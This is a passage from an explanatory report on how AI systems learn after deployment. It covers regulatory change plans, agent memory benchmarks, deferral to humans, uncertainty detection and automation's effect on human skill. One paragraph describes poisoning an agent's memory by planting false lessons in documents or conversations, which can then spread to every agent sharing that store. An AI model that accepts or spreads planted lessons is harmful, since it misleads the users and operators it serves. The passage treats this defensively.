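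A standard statistical test that compares separate groups of users needs about 4.3 million runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 100 to 120 failures per million. Cursor Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day, could collect both sets of runs in about half an hour if every failure were visible. A medical system that reads 1,000 scans a day would need more than 23 years.

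### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, a company that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This would make frequent updates to medical AI impractical. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the company can make the planned changes without another submission.

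The FDA recommends that a plan for changing AI software have three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make. A modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results the new version must achieve. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

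A company with a system for finding lung tumours might plan to retrain it on images from new models of scanner. The protocol could require the new version to find at least as many tumours as the old one, with no more false alarms, on scans kept out of training. The company would not release a version that failed. It would need a new submission if it wanted the system to diagnose a different disease.

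The FDA finalised its guidance on change control plans for AI software in medical devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance covers both manual and automatic updates, including changes for a particular hospital. So it does not rule out continual learning, but the company must specify in advance how the system may change and how the company will check the result.

Even with a plan, rare cases are statistically hard to check. If a new version misses none of 300 test scans showing a rare type of tumour, its true miss rate could still be about 1%. If the tumour is so unusual that the company has no scans of it, the test provides no direct evidence of how well the new version detects it.

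Change control plans therefore suit known kinds of failure better than new ones. A company can promise in advance to retrain on failures of a known kind and specify the test. The plan may also cover retraining on a new kind of failure, but its tests may not include anything similar. If the repair requires a change outside the plan, the company has to go back to the FDA.

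## Keeping lessons in an external memory instead of the weights

A developer can avoid both catastrophic forgetting and retraining by storing lessons in an external memory instead of the weights. After each task, the agent writes down what it learned, then searches these notes when a similar case comes up.

### One lesson from failure to reuse

Suppose a bank uses an agent to answer its customers. A customer writes that she lost her card on holiday and flies home on Friday. The agent posts a new card to her hotel, where it will arrive after she has left. An employee points out that the agent should have sent an emergency card by courier. The agent then writes a rule: "WHEN a customer has lost a card abroad and leaves within five days, THEN send an emergency card by courier." It stores the rule with a question it might ask in a later case, such as "How do I replace a card for someone who is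 travelling?", so that the rule is easier to find.

A month later, a man writes that someone stole his wallet in Lisbon and that he leaves tomorrow. The rule about lost cards will help him only if the agent searches its memory, finds the rule, and recognises that a stolen wallet is the same problem. The agent also has to avoid applying the rule to someone who lost a card at home. An external memory therefore depends on recognising which cases are alike, and brittle systems are often bad at this.

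### A test on 97 banking tasks

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested Spark, a memory of this kind. They work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, so they had an interest in a good result. However, they released their data and test software.

In each of Tablan and colleagues' 97 tasks, an agent talks to a simulated bank customer, played by another language model with a hidden goal. The agent has to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. It can change the bank's database, and it passes if the database ends up in the correct state. Tablan and colleagues ran every task four times, completing the first trial of all 97 before starting the second.

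The study compared three versions of the agent. The baseline searched the policy documents but remembered nothing between trials. The second version had a memory and received only a pass-or-fail result after each trial. The third also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

The two versions with a memory wrote their lessons after the conversation ended, so that a confident mistake mid-conversation could not become a rule. After a correction, the agent had to copy the exact product names and amounts into its rule, and a checking program rejected the rule if any were missing. An agent that knew only that it had failed could record what to avoid but wasn't allowed to guess the right answer.

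| Model | Feedback stored in memory | Trials passed | Tasks passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Pass or fail | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Full corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Full corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |

Mistral Large's success rate was 1.6 times the baseline with pass-or-fail feedback and 2.6 times with corrections. Of the 84 tasks that the baseline never passed, the agent passed 22 at least once with corrections but only 5 with pass-or-fail feedback. Corrections probably helped more because a warning about one wrong action still leaves many others to try.

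The improvement came after the first trial, as expected if the memory was responsible. On the first trial, Mistral Large passed 6 tasks without a memory, 5 with pass-or-fail feedback and 9 with corrections. On the fourth, it passed 7, 14 and 23. On task 050, for example, it failed all four trials without a memory and all four with pass-or-fail feedback, but only the first trial with corrections.

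This improvement doesn't show up in the benchmark's strictest measure, which counts a task only if the agent passes all four trials. Mistral Large scored 3.1% in all three versions. An agent that fails the first trial and learns from it gets no credit for that task, however well it does afterwards.

### How far the banking result goes

The agent met the same 97 tasks four times in the main experiment, so the results measure performance on repeat cases. Tablan and colleagues argue that the memory did more than store answers, because the simulated customer worded things differently each time and the agent had to recognise the situation from the conversation. This is good evidence that a lesson can still help when the wording changes. But the correct actions for each task stayed the same, and the agent had copied them into its rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether a lesson still helps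 when the right answer is slightly different.

The first round of trials is also a small test of whether lessons help with unfamiliar tasks. By the last tasks in that round, the agent's memory already held lessons from most of the others. If those lessons had helped, the agent with corrections should have clearly outperformed the baseline. It passed 9 tasks to the baseline's 6 with Mistral Large, and 26 to 22 with Claude Sonnet 5, but differences this small could be chance. Tablan and colleagues suggest that there was little to carry over because each task depends on its own rule.

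Even on repeat cases, having the right answer in memory was often not enough. Mistral Large never passed 84 of the tasks at baseline, and it still failed every trial of 62 of them after corrections had shown it the right actions. To pass, it also had to find the rule, recognize that it applied and carry out every step. The tasks are also hard in themselves, since in an earlier test the best models passed only about 40% of them even when given the necessary policy documents.

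Tablan and colleagues measured retention by how often an agent that had passed a task passed it again on the next trial. Mistral Large repeated its passes 65% of the time with corrections and 88% with pass-or-fail feedback. The baseline had no lessons to remember but still reached 61%, because it kept passing the same easy tasks. The 65% is therefore weak evidence of reliable retention, though the corrected agent was also attempting harder tasks. The evidence is better for Claude Sonnet 5, which reached 83% compared with 70% for its baseline.

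Both models passed more trials after they exchanged memory stores. Mistral Large passed 28.9% of trials using the lessons that Claude Sonnet 5 had collected, up from 17.0% while building its own store. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 31.4% using Mistral Large's lessons, up from 24.8%, and went from failing every trial of task 050 to passing all four. A company could therefore share lessons among agents that run on different models, whereas it can't copy one model's weight changes into a model with a different design. The lessons came from the same tasks, so this is again a test of repeat cases.

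Tablan and colleagues used only correct feedback in their experiment, which is unrealistic. False corrections are especially damaging when failures are rare. Suppose an agent gets 10 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer catches all 10 but also marks 1% of the 990 correct answers as wrong. About half of the corrections would then teach the agent something false. The researchers also ran each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results varied between runs.

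### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests something harder, whether agents get better at a job as they meet new examples of it. It has six sequences of cases, 301 in all, in which the agent fixes bugs in two software projects, maps radio channels, estimates how long patients will survive a fictional disease, answers questions from an unfamiliar database, plays poker against opponents with fixed habits, or forecasts furniture sales. Each sequence contains a pattern that the agent can discover only from experience. In the database, for example, one group of products has prices in cents and the others have prices in dollars.

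Asawa and colleagues ran each system once with its accumulated experience and once with its memory wiped before every case. The difference is the gain. To compare jobs, they divided it by the most that the system could have gained:

gain = (reward with memory − reward without memory) / (maximum reward − reward without memory)

On the sales forecasts, Claude Code, a programming agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.80 with its experience and 0.42 without it. The maximum was 1, so the gain was 0.38 of a possible 0.58, or about 65%. This measure separates learning from ability, because a strong model that learns nothing has a gain of zero.

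The simplest system tested was plain in-context learning, which keeps the whole history in the model's context window. The notepad system has the model keep its own notes. Mem0 extracts facts from each step and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each case. The table also gives each system's reward relative to the score of GPT-5.4 without a memory.

| System | Model | Gain | Reward | Total cost of all six jobs |
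|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $39 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues concluded that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. It had the highest reward and gain overall and clearly beat ACE and the GPT-5.4 notepad, but Mem0 matched its gain when both used the same model, and both gains have margins of error of 6 to 9 points. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page listed a gain of 22.4% for Mem0 and 18.9% for plain in-context learning with GPT-5.4. It still included the original 12 systems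 and no newer models.

The result also depends on the sequences being short. The longest has 120 cases, but keeping everything becomes impractical in a job that lasts for years. If each case added 10,000 tokens, a million-token context would be full after 100 cases, and the agent would have to select or summarise what it keeps.

Memory systems did better in a later test, *SCLATE* (2026), which compared ten setups on ten models over 346 rounds of work. Every setup with a memory beat the same agent without one. However, some of the agents already kept their own notes, and adding a separate memory system to these lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. So some memory seems better than none, but it's much less clear that a more elaborate memory is better than a simple one.

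### How agents misuse their experience

Some agents in Continual Learning Bench overreacted to the latest result, including one sales forecaster that had the long-run trend in its history. After scoring 0.945 out of 1, it decided that it had predicted too many sales in New York and flattened its five-year forecast for a king-size bed frame to about 228 a year. It then scored 0.936, decided that it had predicted too few, and forecast that sales of the same bed frame would rise from 321 to 580 over five years.

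Other agents failed to use information they already had. One had read several studies of the fictional disease that together described all 36 patient groups whose survival it had to estimate. When a later study left out the details that defined 28 of the groups, the agent decided that those groups belonged to another study. It gave all 28 the same survival figures and scored almost nothing.

A memory can also make an agent perform much worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the game's standard bet) when it started each hand afresh, but 115 when it had a notepad.

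Asawa and colleagues split the agents' gain into two parts, stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first case after conditions change, such as the first hand against a new poker opponent, when the agent has only older experience to use. Plasticity is the gain on later cases under the same conditions. ACE and plain in-context learning with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. This result is relevant to new cases, but the evidence is thin because conditions change only 14 times across the six jobs, and some of the changes bring back an earlier opponent.

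Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, more carefully controlled what there was to learn. They built sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks so that parts of earlier solutions would be useful later, and compared them with ordinary sequences, where earlier solutions might not help. On the purpose-built sequences, memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new lessons. On ordinary sequences and on tasks held back for testing, gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. They conclude that memory designs need to better balance learning new things with reliably reusing old ones.

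New cases made from familiar parts may be easier. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), agents that act in an environment first gained experience on basic tasks and then attempted longer ones that combined three to six actions. The experience helped substantially, and the benefit stayed fairly steady as the combinations got longer. This is promising for cases like Koopman's construction worker holding a stop sign, where each element is ordinary and only the combination is new. The result may not carry over to cases with an unfamiliar element.

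### Newer models take better notes

Most of the models in Continual Learning Bench were several months old by the end of 2026, and later models seem to learn better from notes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests this with *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. The test resembles Patel's saxophone analogy because the agent plays the same difficult game repeatedly and relies on notes to remember details between games.

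Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found little sign of learning. Scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 games. With a guide written by an experienced player, models completed only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives. Poor notes were therefore only part of the problem, because the models also had trouble acting on good ones. A more detailed guide later helped more.

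Epoch AI then began comparing each model's best score after ten games with its best score when it had only two. By October, according to Epoch's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models completed 2 or 3 more. Claims from early 2026 that agents can't learn from notes are therefore out of date. However, allowing 18 games instead of 10 made little difference, and the models were still practicing a game they had already played.

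### How memories decay and mislead

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains that keeping lessons in an external store moves the stability-plasticity trade-off out of the weights but does not remove it. An agent that saves everything learns quickly, but its store fills with duplicates and contradictions that make the useful lessons harder to find. An agent that saves very little may lack a lesson it needs later.

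Agents often combine old lessons into more general ones to keep the store small. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without a memory. After each puzzle, the model rewrote its lessons with the correct solution available. By the tenth round, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so repeated rewriting caused the damage, not bad evidence. In ten repeat runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, the average success rate fell from 58.5% without a memory to 38.5% after ten rounds.

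More capable models declined later or less, but they still declined. GPT-5.5, with full control over its memory, rose from 78% to a peak of 80% and then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still higher than without a memory.

Zhang and colleagues found three causes: the agents combined lessons from cases that did not belong together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and drew rules that were too narrow when they had seen only near-identical cases. Losing the conditions is particularly harmful for edge cases. For example, "stop at a green light if a police officer raises a hand" might become "stop if someone raises a hand", which would make a car brake for a person hailing a taxi. A summary of mostly ordinary cases may also leave out the exception that made a rare case worth recording.

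One remedy is to keep the original records. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose whether to keep, delete or combine records, the agents mostly kept them unchanged and were twice as accurate as agents forced to combine them. But records accumulate with every case, so the agent will eventually have to summarise or discard some. Tablan and colleagues cite measurements by Zahn and Chana in which compressing an agent's context lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some of its instructions.

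A lesson can also go out of date. Halfway through the database job in Continual Learning Bench, the owner changes the tables, and an agent that trusts its old notes will look up prices in the wrong column. The agent has to notice the change and replace the old lesson, not just add another one. An outside audit of Epoch's board-game test found that agents' notes were often contradictory and full of irrelevant anecdotes.

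Spark deals with conflicts by protecting its verified rules. An agent may not contradict or weaken one. If two similar situations need different actions, the agent writes a single rule with a branch for each. This works when every correction is right, as in the banking experiment. If an employee's correction were wrong, this protection would make the mistake harder to remove.

Even a correct lesson can reduce performance when an agent applies it to the wrong kind of task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested agents on 12 rounds of code repairs that included several kinds of bug. With the stored lessons held fixed, a lesson that helped with one kind of bug could improve or reduce overall performance, depending only on how widely the agent was allowed to retrieve it. The proposed solution is to use each lesson only on the kind of task it came from. This is safer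 for repeat cases, but it prevents a lesson from helping with a new kind of task.

Finally, an attacker can plant a false lesson in the conversations, documents or websites an agent learns from. An ordinary deceptive message affects one conversation, but a false lesson, once stored, can affect every later case that resembles it. If many agents share the memory, as they can with Spark, one planted lesson may reach all of them. Spark has a filter that rejects malicious entries, but the banking experiment included no attackers, so it doesn't show how well the filter works. Developers can limit the damage by requiring a person to approve any lesson that affects money or safety, and by recording where each lesson came from so they can remove everything from a bad source. Removal is much harder once training has mixed the lessons into the weights.

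## Recognising an unfamiliar case and asking a human

Most of the corrections described so far came after a mistake. A system that asks a human before it acts can avoid the mistake, even in a new case. But it has to ask at the right moment, and the human has to answer well.

### Deferring when confidence is low

The simplest method is to set a confidence threshold and defer every case below it to a human. Engineers judge the result by its coverage, the share of cases the system keeps, and by its error rate on those cases. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans. It is 99% confident about 900 of them and gets 9 wrong, and it is 70% confident about the other 100 and gets 30 wrong. Without a threshold, its error rate is 3.9%. With a confidence threshold of 90%, it keeps only the first 900 scans, so its coverage is 90% and its error rate on them is 1%.

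*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the study of this trade-off to work by Chow in 1970. The best threshold for asking depends on how bad a mistake is compared with asking a question. If a mistake is 20 times as bad and the human is always right, the system should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 20.

This rule requires a calibrated model, meaning one that is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Brittle systems are often poorly calibrated on edge cases. If all 9 confident mistakes in the example were rare diseases that the model mistook for common ones, the threshold would catch none of them.

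### How well language models know when they are wrong

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large language models can be fairly well calibrated on familiar kinds of multiple-choice question. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly. These predictions were good on the kinds of question used in training but less well calibrated on new kinds of task, where an edge case is most likely to fall. Later training can also damage calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before the training that turned it into an assistant, and less closely afterwards.

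*Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared two smaller OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The newer model made about two-thirds fewer errors and gave almost as many correct answers, but it was still wrong on 54% of the questions it answered. Models released since then may do better.

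The same article blames how developers score models. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost nine points and a right answer earned one, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% confident. A developer could use such a test to reward models for deferring, but the test would still need questions that resemble the edge cases.

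### Learning when to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for the human's accuracy. A model that is 70% confident should decide the case itself if the available human would be right only 60% of the time. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with including human decisions in the calculation, in an approach called learning to defer.

In the version that *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) describes, the developer first trains a model h and then a separate function r, which decides who handles each case. If r(x) is 0, the model answers. If r(x) is j, human expert j answers. The loss is:

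L = 1[r(x) = 0] × 1[h(x) ≠ y] + Σⱼ 1[r(x) = j] × cⱼ(x, y)

Each bracket preceded by a 1 equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The right answer is y. The loss is 1 if the model answers wrongly and cⱼ if expert j answers, where cⱼ can include both the expert's mistakes and the expert's time.

Gradient descent cannot minimise this loss directly, because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change whether the model or the human answers, and so gives no direction for improving the weights. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute and try to prove that minimising it also minimises the original loss.

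Learned deferral can correct known overconfidence. If past records show that the model is right on only 60% of a certain kind of scan while doctors are right on 90%, the deferral rule r can learn to pass those scans to a doctor even when the model is 99% confident. This helps with repeat cases, but for a new kind of case the records contain neither the model's mistakes nor the doctors' answers, so r has little to learn from.

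The usual setup also assumes that an expert is always free. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies experts with limited capacity, where each question makes later ones wait longer. The downside of asking therefore depends on the length of the queue. In a sudden emergency, many systems may ask at once, as happened to Waymo's remote help desk during a city blackout. In the paper's setting, the system also learns the right answer only for the cases it defers. If it confidently handles a case itself and gets it wrong, it receives no correction, so its worst blind spots can persist.

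### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A developer can use out-of-distribution detection, which measures how unusual an input is, instead of relying on the model's confidence in its answer. A common method converts each input into a list of numbers representing its features and finds the distance to the nearest training example. If the distance is above a threshold, the system refers the input to a human. An image of a loose horse on a motorway might be far from every training image, even if the driving model classifies the horse as a motorcycle with 99% confidence.

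The result depends heavily on the features. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on, although a person would easily see the difference.

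How hard an input is to handle doesn't always match how unusual it looks. A car painted with flowers may be far from the training data, but other drivers treat it like any other car. Koopman's construction worker holding a stop sign may look much like a pedestrian resting a hand on the post, yet the two require different actions. A detector that measures overall similarity to the training data could flag the painted car and miss the worker.

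### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if hard cases are rare. Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions and would get 100 of them wrong without help. A detector flags 90% of these hard cases and 1% of the rest:

| | Hard cases | Other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

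The system makes about 10,090 requests, 99% of them unnecessary, and still misses 10 hard cases. Yet its detector would be excellent by the usual research measure, which is how often a randomly chosen hard case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. If both sets of scores followed bell curves with the same spread, the hard case would score higher about 99.5% of the time. For half the requests to be necessary, the detector would have to flag only about 1 in 11,000 ordinary cases.

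A stricter threshold reduces the number of requests but misses more hard cases. If the system flagged 60% of the hard cases and 0.1% of the rest, it would make about 1,060 requests and miss 40 hard cases. That is about 9,030 fewer requests but 30 more mistakes, which is worthwhile only if avoiding about 300 requests matters more than avoiding one mistake. This may be true when the mistake is a misfiled invoice, but not when it is a car crash.

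Random checks are a poor way to find the hard cases that the detector misses. If a human reviewed a random 1% of the unflagged decisions in the original example (about 9,900), they would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any of the 10 missed cases.

### KnowNo and robots that ask

An engineer can also choose the success rate first and let the system determine how often it needs to ask a human. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this with KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one.

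Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. In KnowNo, a language model writes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and KnowNo keeps every option above a certain threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

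The cut-off comes from 400 practice scenarios in which people have marked the right option. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option. For a success rate of 85%, the program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st, because 85% of 401 is 340.85, which it rounds up. If that score is 0.8, the right option had a probability of at least 20% in 341 of the scenarios, so KnowNo keeps every option with at least 20%. If the model gave the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, KnowNo would keep both and the robot would ask. Ren and colleagues actually used a slightly more cautious cut-off, to allow for an unrepresentative practice set.

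They tested a mobile robot in an office kitchen with a target of 85%. Without help, it chose a correct plan 62% of the time but completed only 51% of its tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. With KnowNo, it asked for help in 67% of the tasks, chose a correct plan 87% of the time and completed 76% of the tasks. A simpler method that added up the model's probabilities needed help in 81% of the tasks to plan equally well. KnowNo also reached its target with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain option letters, but needed help 86% of the time. The guarantee therefore holds even with a poorly calibrated model, although the robot has to ask for help more often.

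The guarantee has two conditions that edge cases can violate. New scenarios must come from the same distribution as the practice ones, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in a workshop. The person must also answer correctly. If people chose wrongly in a tenth of the 67% of tasks where the robot asked, the success rate would fall by up to 6.7 percentage points.

The 85% is also an average over all scenarios. If 1% of them were edge cases, the robot could fail every one without asking and still meet its target. The developer could calibrate separately on rare cases, but would need a good number of examples of them.

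### Asking for help before a catastrophe

Some mistakes are so serious that an average success rate is not enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether an agent can learn a job without making one such mistake. The agent faces a sequence of situations, and in each it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of surviving the whole sequence is the product of these chances. If every action were 99.99% safe, the agent would have only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

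Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor:

regret = Πₜ μ(xₜ, mentor's action) − Πₜ μ(xₜ, agent's action)

Here xₜ is the situation at step t, and μ is the chance that an action in it avoids catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows. This is much stricter than the usual goal in learning theory, which only requires the average loss per step to approach zero. A car that crashed once a year could meet the usual goal if it drove further every year. The agent never sees μ, because in reality people observe whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

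To carry lessons over, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

So copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as asking again, and L limits how fast safety falls as the situations become less alike. Without an assumption like this, one wrong action could be fatal however familiar the situation looked. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent would then have to avoid every mistake, which is impossible in general even when the mentor's behaviour is fairly simple.

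But local generalisation alone isn't enough. Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action, so asking about one region gives no information about any other.

Suppose there are 10,000 regions, 1,000,000 steps and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The questions cover at most a tenth of the regions. In the others, the agent can only guess, and half of its guesses are wrong. In the proof, a wrong action has an average 0.0025% chance of causing catastrophe. Over about 900,000 steps, the agent's chance of survival is roughly 1 in 77,000.

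The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The formal condition is that the mentor's policy, the rule linking situations to actions, belongs to a known class with a finite VC or Littlestone dimension. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary combinations of answers the policies in a class can produce. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also be partly random, so that an adversary can't choose each one exactly.

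The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. On a small, random share of steps, it asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. On other steps, it picks a policy according to the weights and looks up the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the action this policy recommends. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor; otherwise, it takes the recommended action. The random questions limit how often the agent makes mistakes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

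Plaut and colleagues prove that, with n features describing each situation, regret over T steps shrinks at least as fast as about T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps with questions at least as fast as about T^(−1/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper limit on questions over 1,000,000 steps is 10% of steps with one feature and 72% with ten. With ten features, the limit would take about 10⁸⁴ steps to fall to 1%. An agent could do much better in practice, but the theorem provides little practical assurance for a car that reads thousands of pixels. The number of questions can also grow as situations become more spread out, which happens when new kinds keep appearing.

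The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor's actions were only 99.99% safe, the theorem would guarantee only that the agent comes close to the same 37%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI at all where no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that must also do their job well. This is harder because an agent can avoid catastrophe by choosing a safe action that achieves nothing, and because its actions affect which situations it meets later, sometimes permanently. In their example, one of two unknown actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent learning alone cannot find out which is which without risking permanent failure, but a mentor can show it. With assumptions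 like those in the earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rarer.

Earlier work by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy proved similar results for a finite number of possible situations, where the agent could eventually ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many, which is more realistic because the same road scene never occurs twice. However, Kosoy's agent can eventually outperform a mediocre mentor if the mentor always acts safely and sometimes chooses the best action.

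These theorems support asking for help in new cases, but they depend on a similarity measure that treats the construction worker and the resting pedestrian as different, and on a mentor who is always available and attentive.

### People as a backstop

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people struggle in this role. She was writing about industrial plants and argued from earlier research. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the hardest tasks. The operator must take over when something goes wrong, but has had little recent practice. While the system works, the operator must watch a process in which almost nothing happens, and people cannot stay attentive to that for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may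 need the most spending on training.

If a system asks for help when it needs it, a person doesn't have to watch it constantly. But if most alerts are needless, the person still has to find rare problems among many ordinary cases. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

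About 0.9% of the requests in the base-rate example are real hard cases. If reviewers also missed 30% of the 90 hard cases that the detector flagged, they would overlook 27. With the 10 that the detector missed, the system would get 37 of the 100 hard cases wrong, even though the detector caught 90% of them.

### Does using AI erode human skill?

Researchers have tested Bainbridge's worry about lost practice in colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI systems can mark possible adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

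Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

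This is suggestive, but more than the doctors' skill changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had AI. A change in patients could explain why the rate fell both with and without AI. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which would happen if those rates were partly due to luck.

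In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the result as skill reallocation, meaning that doctors who have AI to point out growths may practise spotting them less and pay more attention to other parts of the examination. They argued that this becomes dangerous when hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and proposed that doctors regularly work with it switched off. In reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

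Later evidence is more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed one centre for three years and found no decline in unaided detection across more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Some of the study's researchers had helped develop the AI system. The editorial states that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, although all the doctors in that study were experienced. In *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026), Okumura's team accepted that the studies differed too much for definitive conclusions.

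*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors over 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, this final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate.

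The Norwegian result makes a large, general loss of skill less likely, but it doesn't directly contradict the Polish one. The Polish doctors found just as many advanced adenomas per patient after they started using AI, so if they lost skill, it was probably in finding smaller growths. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

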